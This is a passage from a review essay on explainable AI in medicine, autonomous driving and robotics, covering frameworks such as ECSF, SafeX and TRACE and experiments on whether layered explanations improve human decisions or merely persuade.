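Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" evidence. SHAP and LIME can give different results depending on how they sample the data, and a model can be biased even if its workings are visible. Developers should therefore report how stable their explanations are, store them with the version of the model that produced them, and test performance, bias and safety separately. Yet Gigiu also calls explanations "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material", which is hard to reconcile with treating them as only corroborative. The cautious view has better support because explanation methods often fail basic checks.

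Nobody has yet tried the ECSF in a working NHS setting. Gigiu recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as help with clinical documentation, and suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, a UK scheme for testing how to regulate medical AI.

### One hazard in a simulated sepsis model

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model estimates a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results. SHAP values for many patients show that it relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives too little weight to lactate and breathing rate. It might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, for example a young adult with a normal white cell count.

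The developer logs this hazard, with an analysis of how the failure could happen, affect patients and be prevented. The developer then adds training data and retrains the model. New SHAP values show a better balance between the inputs, and LIME explanations of individual predictions match what clinicians would expect. These results go into the safety case. Clinicians also review contrasting cases on a dashboard, and after release the model is audited regularly for changes in how much each input matters.

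Gigiu gives no figures for any of these steps. The hazard was that the model would miss cases of sepsis, but the evidence that the developer fixed this is a change in SHAP values. A model could weigh its inputs more evenly and still miss the same patients. A safety officer would need to know what proportion of unusual cases the model missed before and after retraining.

Lactate's low influence might also partly reflect missing results, because hospitals often measure it only when staff already suspect a serious illness. In this example, SHAP is most useful for identifying a group of patients on whom the developer should test the model.

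### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, objected to using explanations in decisions about individual patients. They described how current methods can fail in such cases and advised against requiring clinical AI to be explainable. In the absence of suitable methods, they preferred rigorous validation, both internal (on data from the same source as the training data) and external (on data from elsewhere).

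A doctor must judge whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, often with only intuition to go on. For example, a heat map may mark the part of a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia. The network may have responded to the cloudy lung tissue or to the edge of a tube that crosses the same area. The map looks the same in both cases, and a doctor who can see the pneumonia will naturally assume that the network responded to the tissue.

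Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that explanations can be useful at a general level, so their objection applies more to the ECSF's validation checkpoint, which relies on explanations of single predictions, than to its hazard identification. Gigiu cites their article but does not answer the objection directly, beyond requiring other tests as well.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can be sure that the network recognised the same thing as the doctor. But health records contain items a doctor understands, such as glucose and body mass index. If an explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the prediction for that patient. Doctors who report such cases can also help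 developers find wider faults.

This answers only part of the objection, because a doctor who knows what glucose means still depends on the explanation method to measure its influence correctly. Cinà and colleagues accept that these methods can be wrong and advise developers to use a simple, readable model whenever possible. They mention a stroke model that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as easy to read as a conventional medical score.

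They also argue that developers should validate every model thoroughly and decide separately whether it needs explanations. A tool that speeds up image reconstruction may need none, while one that predicts complications may need them so that doctors can assess the reasons for a risk. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may not represent ordinary patients. An explanation could show that a model is implausible before anyone pays for a trial.

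Critics of explanation often argue that doctors prescribe effective drugs without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues reply that different medical tools require different levels of understanding. For example, only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because its users need to control how it can fail. This is a reasonable argument for training the users of medical AI, but they can learn when a tool fails without an explanation of each output.

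Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning. It can improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) includes a similar argument by analogy with the ideal gas law, a simplified model that helps people understand real gases.

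The analogy is weak in one respect: scientists know the pressures and temperatures at which the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, but a doctor who sees a LIME explanation usually has no such guide to whether the approximation holds for a particular patient. An explanation could also help a clinician justify a decision that the model made for a different reason, as the bank's letter did for the refused loan. Experiments can test whether explanations make clinicians more accurate.

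A patient may need a different kind of justification. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a treatment decision must fit the patient's values and preferences, and that the patient must be able to see that it does. They distinguish this from making the algorithm transparent. Suppose a system recommends removing a singer's larynx because surgery offers the best chance of survival. Even a perfect account of how the scans led to this recommendation would not show whether the singer would accept a somewhat higher risk of death to keep their voice. The justification layer relates inputs to outputs, so it could address this only if the patient's preferences were among the inputs.

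The amount of explanation needed may also depend on the setting. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a systematic review of arguments about AI that supports clinical decisions, found that some authors would require more explanation for more consequential decisions. Some would accept less where patients have no good alternative, such as in regions with few specialists.

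None of these replies undermines the case for validation, and Cinà and colleagues agree that explanation cannot replace it. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether clinicians should see explanations of individual predictions.

### A survey of dental care in Romania

Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 people in Romania. About half were dental professionals, and the others included lawyers, forensic physicians, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. 87.8% would not trust an AI recommendation if its reasoning could not be verified, and 91.3% wanted developers to test AI on diverse groups of patients before approval, so most evidently wanted both explanation and validation.

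The survey measures attitudes, not behaviour, so a dentist who gave this answer might still follow an unexplained recommendation when busy. "Verified" could also mean anything from reading a plausible sentence to testing the model. Only 56.1% of respondents reported a basic knowledge of AI principles, and respondents' median familiarity with AI testing standards was 2 out of 10. Many would therefore have to rely on someone else to verify the reasoning.

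The sample was not random, and two-thirds of it came from the Bucharest area, so the percentages may not apply to Romanian professionals in general.

Respondents also picked from a list what the traceability of AI decisions should involve, and 78.4% chose clear responsibilities for the developer and clinician, 73.5% information for the patient, and 67.2% records of where the training data came from. These choices, none of which a saliency map would provide, are closer to record traceability and accountability than to the traceability layer.

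### Explanations as safety checks in road vehicles

A self-driving car may have to brake before anyone could read an explanation. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 publications and describes both explanations for passengers and engineers and interpretable models that check a neural network while the car is driving.

Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system traceable if an outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain of a decision from input to output. A system that relies on a black box cannot meet this definition, and one made entirely of readable parts may be too large to follow. The traceability layer is less demanding because it requires only a connection to the model's internal states. A saliency map could meet that requirement without making the system traceable by their definition.

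Kuznietsov and colleagues call a decision justifiable if someone can explain why it was good, without necessarily explaining how the system computed it. What counts as good depends on the field and on the designers' ethical framework. Suppose a car brakes because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, just as a child runs into the road. Braking was justifiable, but the developers would still need to fix the error. Unlike Kuznietsov and colleagues, Preece and colleagues require a link between justification and traceability, which could expose such a case.

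The review divides the research into five uses of explanation:

- *interpretable design*: the driving system itself is readable;
- *surrogate models*: a readable model approximates a black box;
- *interpretable monitoring*: a readable model checks a black box's output;
- *auxiliary explanations*: the system produces extra information, such as heat maps, along with its decisions;
- *interpretable safety validation*: a readable program creates dangerous situations in which to test the car before release.

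Traffic sign recognition is a simple case of monitoring. Kronenberger and colleagues check a network's label against visual concepts such as colours, shapes and symbols. If the label is "stop sign" but the monitor detects a blue circle, the mismatch is a reason to distrust the label. Hacker and colleagues' monitor covers parts of the image to find which ones affect the label, then measures how much the resulting saliency map differs from a stored map for that type of sign. This comparison could show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image even when the label is correct.

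A monitor of this kind does not have to persuade anyone, so it avoids the risk that people will accept a map because it looks plausible. However, a monitor that is too simple or biased may miss an unsafe action, and a complex one may use too much of the car's computing power. Schmidt and colleagues built a readable monitor for a car's planned movements but evaluated it only on lane changes. Kuznietsov and colleagues found no user studies of monitoring methods and note that these methods are not designed for trust calibration.

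One of the auxiliary methods in the review comes close to linking two layers, justification and traceability. Kim and colleagues trained a second network to write reasons for a car's actions in driving videos. They aligned its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the picture, with that of the network controlling the car. This ties the written reasons to the controller's internal states, as such a link should, but only weakly, because attention weights are an unreliable guide to what caused an output.

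Kuznietsov and colleagues propose SafeX, a framework that combines several of these methods. It would attach a monitor to each of a car's main functions: perceiving the surroundings, planning a path, and controlling the vehicle. For example, one readable model could check whether the car had detected pedestrians correctly, and another could check whether the planned path was safe. If a monitor found a fault, a readable backup could take over. SafeX would also answer users' questions. It remains a concept, with no test results for the whole design.

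An assurance layer for a car would need separate error rates for different groups of pedestrians. Kuznietsov and colleagues mention research showing that pedestrian detectors are more likely to miss children and people with darker skin. They found no standard that explicitly addressed learned AI in self-driving cars. The International Organization for Standardization later published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024.

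Newer systems can give reasons as they drive. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes a short causal explanation of a scene and plans the car's path. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version without written reasoning. Further training raised the quality of the reasoning by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. In road tests, the model responded in 99 milliseconds.

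These results suggest that written reasoning can improve driving without slowing the system too much. *Exploring the Unseen* (Yeong, Panduru and Walsh, 2025) identified the trade-off between explanation and real-time performance as a central difficulty for self-driving cars. But as with the poker-playing models, consistency shows only that the action matched the text. A developer could test whether the text gave the real cause by removing a cyclist it mentions from the scene and checking whether the planned path changes.

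Passengers may not want an explanation for every action a vehicle takes. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, cite a study in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies called for an explanation, but saw less need for one in ordinary driving. Crash investigators may also need a record of ordinary driving, because the events that lead to a crash can begin while everything still looks normal.

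### What TRACE records

A warehouse robot stops without warning and a worker walks into it. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, uses this example to show why a robot should record its reasons as it acts. The proposed framework, TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), divides each decision into four layers:

- *Semantic perception* identifies objects and records the sensor data behind each one.
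- *Belief reasoning* estimates things that the sensors cannot observe directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked or where a pedestrian intends to go.
- *Action synthesis* compares possible actions and chooses one.
- *Execution verification* compares what the robot did with what it intended to do, and stores the record.

An object in the perception layer has five parts:

e = ⟨id, class, pose, **c**, S⟩

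Here *id* identifies the object, *class* is its category, *pose* is its position and orientation, and **c** gives the system's confidence in each possible category. S records the evidence by listing each contributing sensor's name, the weight of its contribution and the region where it detected the object. An investigator can therefore trace the label "pedestrian" back to the laser scan or camera image it came from.

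The belief layer connects these objects in a graph. If the robot concludes that an aisle is blocked, arrows lead from that conclusion back to the objects that support it, and each arrow has a probability. The action layer then stores the robot's command, the alternatives, the reason for the choice, and the conditions that would have changed it.

In Temel's example, the robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The recorded reason is a pedestrian at 1.5 metres with a collision risk of 0.70. According to the record, the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. The chain of evidence starts with a laser scan, followed by a cluster of points, the label "pedestrian", the distance, the risk and the command to stop.

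An investigator could test these counterfactual conditions by rerunning the decision. If the robot still stopped with the worker at 2.1 metres, the record would be wrong or incomplete. Temel reports no such test. The two conditions also conflict if a worker is 2.5 metres away and the risk is only 0.1, and the record does not show which one would take priority.

### Results from 500 simulated decisions

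Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse measuring 50 by 30 metres. The robot made ten decisions a second in five situations, including a clear path, a nearby pedestrian and a forklift on a collision course. Each situation lasted 100 decisions. Temel also programmed in faults, such as missing camera data and damaged links between objects and their evidence.

| Measure | What it measures | Reported result |
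|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | The share of factors in a decision that have a recorded chain back to sensor data | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | The share of the period that the records cover | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | The share of decisions with the action, the alternatives and the reason all on record | 98.1% |

If a decision to stop depended on four factors and the record linked three of them to sensor data, its evidence traceability would be 75%. Keeping the records added about 0.12 milliseconds to each decision.

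Temel puts reconstructability at 98.1% but also reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which gives 95.4%. The lower figure fits the simulation better, because Temel set the reason to be cut short in 2% of cases and the counterfactuals to time out in 2.5%. If these faults occur independently, about 95.6% of records (0.98 × 0.975) should have neither. The result therefore largely reproduces the failure rates Temel chose and gives little evidence of how often a physical robot would lose part of a record.

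The comparison with other methods is also weak. Temel estimates evidence traceability at 25–30% for LIME and 30–35% for SHAP, based on what the methods are designed to do, and did not run either one. Both explain single predictions, so they were unlikely to score well on keeping a continuous record of decisions.

More importantly, the measures check whether information is present, not whether it is true. Suppose the robot stopped because its network mistook a coat on a hook for a person. The record could link "pedestrian at 1.5 metres" to the correct laser scan and score 100% on all three measures. An investigator who looked at the stored region might recognise the coat, but the record would not show why the network labelled it a person. Temel acknowledges that nobody has tested whether investigators find the records useful and the framework still needs trials on physical robots.

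Storage could limit the records further. Temel estimates that a robot would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day, so keeping six months of full records for 100,000 robots would take more than 30 petabytes. The proposed solution keeps full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions the system has flagged. If a worker reported an injury two days after it happened and the system had not flagged the decision involved, the investigator would have only a summary.

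### How TRACE compares with the three layers

Both schemes have layers, but the layers do different jobs. In TRACE, they are steps in making a decision. In the scheme that Preece, Cerutti and colleagues restated for the military, they are different kinds of support for a decision. The closest matches are these:

| TRACE layer | Closest part of a layered explanation | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
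| Semantic perception | Traceability | It links a label to sensor data, but not to the internal states of the network that chose the label |
| Belief reasoning | Traceability and justification | One graph records both how the robot reached a conclusion and what the conclusion means |
| Action synthesis | Justification | It includes counterfactuals, which Preece and colleagues use as their example of assurance |
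| Execution verification | Record traceability | It checks whether the robot carried out the command, which the three layers do not cover |
| No equivalent | Assurance | TRACE records no policy and no evidence of general reliability |

TRACE is strongest where readable steps produce the decision. If the planner actually compares the distance with a threshold of 2 metres, the record of that comparison describes part of the decision's cause, as a line in a MYCIN trace does. The neural network that detects the pedestrian remains a black box. A developer could add a relevance map of the network's activity to the perception record, which would bring that record closer to the traceability layer.

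TRACE could in turn improve the explanation object. The object describes a single decision, but an accident investigator needs the sequence of decisions that led to a collision. It also has no place to record, for example, that a robot decided to stop but kept rolling because its brakes were worn.

The missing assurance layer matters most for the thresholds. The record shows that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, but not who chose that distance or why. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It covers 0.2 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 1.5), or about 1.33 metres, while braking. It needs about 1.53 metres to stop, slightly more than the 1.5 metres in Temel's example. The robot could still hit the worker even if it followed its rule and the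 decision was perfectly recorded.

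## Whether layered explanations help people decide

When Barrett-Powell and colleagues described the SUE platform in 2020, they planned experiments to measure how useful layered explanations are to newly formed coalition teams. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The Cardiff researchers later ran studies with people, but these examined how teammates communicate and how people use particular kinds of explanation, so the evidence on layering is indirect.

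An experiment can measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the system, whether it makes them trust the system more, or whether it helps them make better decisions. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or worse.

### What the Cardiff group tested

Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding human-machine team communication from an explainable-AI perspective*, compared how people communicate with human teammates and with AI-controlled robots in scenarios such as disaster relief. People used several strategies, but under all of them they tended to give the robots explicit orders and send other people vaguer, more implicit messages. Large language models could recognise the explanatory purpose of a message as well as people, so people may not need to spell everything out to robots that use such models.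 The study did not test layered explanations.

In an earlier study with only human players, *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024), groups of two to four people had 20 minutes to clear dangerous objects from a simulated area. Each player had a sensor that could be wrong about whether an object was dangerous. The 20 sessions produced 2,607 messages, and four researchers labelled 1,000 of them. No message was labelled "why" by at least three of the four. The most common messages, which players could send by pressing a button, gave a sensor reading and the probability that it was correct. This suggests that people in a hurry mainly want to know what a teammate has found and how reliable it is.

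Teams that sent more messages collected fewer objects (a correlation of −0.28), but more of what they collected was dangerous (0.30). With only 20 sessions, correlations this weak could easily be due to chance.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers included Preece and Braines, is the closest the group came to testing layers. The study used concept bottleneck models, which first detect concepts that people can name and then use only those concepts to choose a label. For a photo of skin, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". Some participants also had sliders that changed a concept's value and showed whether the label changed, and some had saliency maps as well. The concepts resemble a justification layer, the sliders provide counterfactuals, and the maps could belong to a traceability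 layer, but nothing in the study corresponds to assurance.

In one experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with suggestions from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. There were eight groups of 13. In testing, the accurate model chose the best move 98.9% of the time, and the inaccurate one 81.3%. The table shows how accurately people played with each.

| What players saw | With the accurate model | With the inaccurate model |
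|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: players who left the sliders alone | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: players who used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| All of these and saliency maps: players who left the sliders alone | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| All of these and saliency maps: players who used them | 83.4% | 86.6% |

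Concepts improved play, with a p-value of 0.042 on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Using the sliders made no significant difference to accuracy. With the accurate model, players who saw only the move and the concepts did best, and those with more information did worse. They would all have done better by simply following the model's suggestions. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who had only the concepts, perhaps because there were more errors to find. These groups are too small to establish either pattern.

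In the other experiment, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology judged ten photos of skin conditions. The model was right about seven. Clinicians with saliency maps were 81.7% accurate, compared with 75.0% for those without, but with six people in each group this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Every clinician had the model, the concepts and the sliders, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these helped.

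Furby and colleagues also found that clinicians agreed with the model's first label 65.6% of the time when they used the sliders and 81.8% when they did not. Because the model was 70% accurate, they concluded that the sliders helped clinicians calibrate their trust. The agreement rates don't show this, because clinicians chose when to use the sliders and may have done so when they already doubted the label. A clinician could also agree with the model on seven photos out of ten and still accept all three of its mistakes.

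### Ratings and decisions

Preece and colleagues expected users to value explanations by example, and there is good evidence that people like them. For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 answers from 455 people online. For each answer, a person saw an input, the model's label and explanations from two of six methods, and chose the better explanation. When examples were an option, people chose them 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heart recordings and 70.9% for speech. For short texts, they preferred LIME, which highlighted words, 70.4% of the time.

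DAIS ITA lists this result on its page about achieving rapid trust in AI. But participants only chose the explanation they thought was better. They did not use it to decide whether the label was right, so the result gives no information about whether examples help people know when to trust a system.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured both ratings and decisions. They randomly assigned 286 people to one of seven types of explanation or to none. Participants answered 14 questions about short scenarios with advice from a virtual agent, which was wrong on five. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when the agent was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

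Participants then rated how well they understood the agent and could use its explanations. The average score out of 210 was 177 for counterfactuals, 158 for no explanation and 145 for probability scores. The gap between counterfactuals and no explanation was fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. Yet the eight groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust, speed or how often they followed the agent's advice. With about 36 people per group, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

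Across all participants, the ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy. Developers who choose explanations based on users' ratings are therefore likely to get a more trusted system, but not necessarily better decisions. The low rating for probability scores also matters for the assurance layer, since Tomsett and colleagues wanted every output to include an estimate of uncertainty. People might benefit from such an estimate even if they don't regard it as much of an explanation.

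A recent exchange about clinical AI raised the same problem. A study had found that people rated a system that adapted its explanations to their emotions as clearer and more trustworthy than a basic version, although both used the same model to make predictions. In *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, Sorin and Klang (2026) objected that adapting explanations in this way might also make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agreed that their study had not evaluated whether people relied on the system appropriately.

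### Explanations during teamwork

An explanation that improves understanding can still slow people down. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using a robot that gathers materials for a house in the building game Minecraft. People received no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, or a decision tree showing all the conditions behind its choices. The tree was completely faithful because it was the robot's actual decision procedure.

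In the first experiment, 48 people watched recordings of the game and answered questions every two minutes. The phrase and the tree both helped them understand the robot's current decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their ability to predict what the robot would do next.

In the second, 30 people built the house with the robot, once with each type of explanation. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the phrase than with the tree or no explanation. By a standard conversion of the published statistics, the type of explanation accounted for about 30% of the variation in novices' times that other factors left unexplained, which is a large effect but comes from only 13 people. Experts took longer when they had explanations. Yet participants overall rated the robot with the tree as more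 intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations.

The tree did best on understanding and ratings but did not speed up either group. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading it took attention away from building, and that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do. The researchers divided the participants into novices and experts only after seeing the data, so the difference between the groups needs confirmation. The robot also never gave bad advice, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

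*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) paired people with an AI partner in the cooking game Overcooked. The AI chose subtasks and announced them at important moments, with messages such as "I want to put onion in pot". Of the 38 participants, 14 read the messages, 10 heard them and 14 had none. The average score was 114 with messages and 125 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation (p = 0.136).

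This is weak evidence that the messages made no difference. The published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely but substantial harm is possible. Participants who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points per session, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who had none, but these differences were not significant either. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions, so they effectively played the earlier ones without them.

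### When the advice is wrong

An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy by making them follow the system more often. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone and uses a system that is right 75% of the time. If a persuasive explanation makes them accept all of the system's answers, their accuracy rises to 75%, but they no longer catch any of its errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind when 240 people judged used-car prices. The AI's advice combined an assessment of each car's photos with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also received written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted, which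 meant that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

People still followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a conflict made no difference to their decisions. The written explanations made decisions more accurate, but they also did so by making people rely more on the advice in general. Neither addition made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

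Support for a wrong answer can convince doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

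The table shows how physicians responded when either they or the model had been right, grouped by whether they thought at least one source supported the model's answer.

| Situation | Desired response | With apparent support | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | Adopt the model's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, model wrong | Keep own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

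When a wrong answer appeared to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sources might not have caused this, because the researchers did not assign support at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible, which would make them easier to find support for and harder to reject. All the physicians saw the sources, so the study also cannot show how they would have responded to the same answers without them.

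Other research on clinicians is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that wrong AI advice substantially lowered clinicians' performance. Explanations often increased trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

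### Less to read or more to believe

Preece and colleagues designed the explanation object so that each recipient could take the relevant part and ignore the rest. Some of the Minecraft results support this idea. Experts built faster when the screen showed only how the robot chose its actions than when it also showed the robot's estimate of what they were doing. Novices did better with a short phrase than with the full tree.

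But giving people control over the amount of detail may not reduce their workload. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) studied 32 people who read descriptions of the data used to train an AI system. Longer descriptions took more mental effort, but people preferred them and felt they understood the system better. Progressive disclosure, which reveals detail in stages as the reader asks for it, did not effectively reduce the effort. This is the closest evidence on how an explanation object might work in practice, but the study was small and covered only one kind of explanation.

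People may also leave useful parts unopened. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them, and only 7 of the 12 clinicians did. A ranger who reads only the annotations for photo 0417 saves time but won't see the red patch on the feeding platform.

A ranger who opens all three layers faces the opposite risk. The map, the annotations and the test results all concern the same classifier, but they may look like three independent pieces of evidence for the label "gorilla". Software may even have written the annotations from the map, so those two could agree even if the map is wrong. The car-price experiment suggests that people find such agreement persuasive even when it means nothing. Preece and colleagues wanted the layers linked so that people could check them, but visible links might make the whole explanation more convincing to people who don't check them.

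Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling the user what the conflict means for the system's reliability. For the explanation object, software could compare the layers and alert the ranger only to a mismatch, such as a strongly marked region with no annotation. This would give the ranger less to read and avoid presenting agreement as proof, but the ranger would get no warning when all the layers share the same mistake.

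### An experiment that would separate the layers

To measure what each layer contributes, researchers would need to test every combination. Three layers, each present or absent, make eight conditions, from the classifier's label alone to the label with all three layers. They could randomly assign rangers to the eight conditions and ask each ranger to decide whether each of 48 photos contains a gorilla. For each photo, the ranger would answer alone, see the classifier's label with the assigned layers, and then give a final answer.

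The rangers should also judge some photos without any AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians each decided one randomly chosen case without the AI's advice, and they chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. Without a baseline like this, researchers might blame the AI for errors that people would have made anyway.

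The classifier should be right on 36 of the 48 photos and wrong on 12. The errors should be real ones, chosen so that each layer could expose some of them:

| Error (three photos of each) | What could expose it | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels an empty feeding platform "gorilla" | The map marks the platform | Traceability |
| It labels a dark bush "gorilla" | The annotation says "heavy brow ridge", but there is no brow in the photo | Justification |
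| It misses a gorilla in an infrared photo | The test record covers only daylight photos | Assurance |
| It labels a distant chimpanzee "gorilla", with a plausible map and annotations | Nothing in the object | None |

If a layer works as intended, rangers who have it should reject more of the errors it can expose. If it also makes them accept more of the distant chimpanzees, it is persuading them without giving them useful information.

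The main outcomes should be how often rangers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. These invented results show why final accuracy alone would be misleading:

| Result | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| A layer that mainly persuades | 95% | 70% | 79% |
| A layer that helps people discriminate | 85% | 20% | 84% |

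Accuracy rises in both lower rows, but in the middle row rangers accept far more errors. The persuasive layer would do serious harm if the classifier became less accurate, for example after a change of camera.

Researchers should measure the other outcomes separately. They can test understanding by asking rangers to predict the classifier's answer for new photos. They should record how long each decision takes, and ask about workload, trust and preference at the end. They should also classify rangers as novices or experts before the experiment starts.

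Extra groups could answer questions the eight conditions leave open. One could receive the full object with a map from a network with random weights. If this map increased acceptance as much as the real one, the real map's effect on acceptance would not depend on what the classifier had learned. Another group could receive all three layers without links, and a third could see each layer only on request.

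The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose a layer reduces the acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30%, and each person's decisions are correlated at 0.2. About 190 people across the eight groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the same reduction for only one kind of error would take about 330 people. Researchers would need roughly 760 to detect a change of ten percentage points in one layer's effect when another layer is present. Few reserves or armies could spare that many specialists, so researchers might run the full design with trained volunteers and then test the most promising combinations on a smaller group of professionals.
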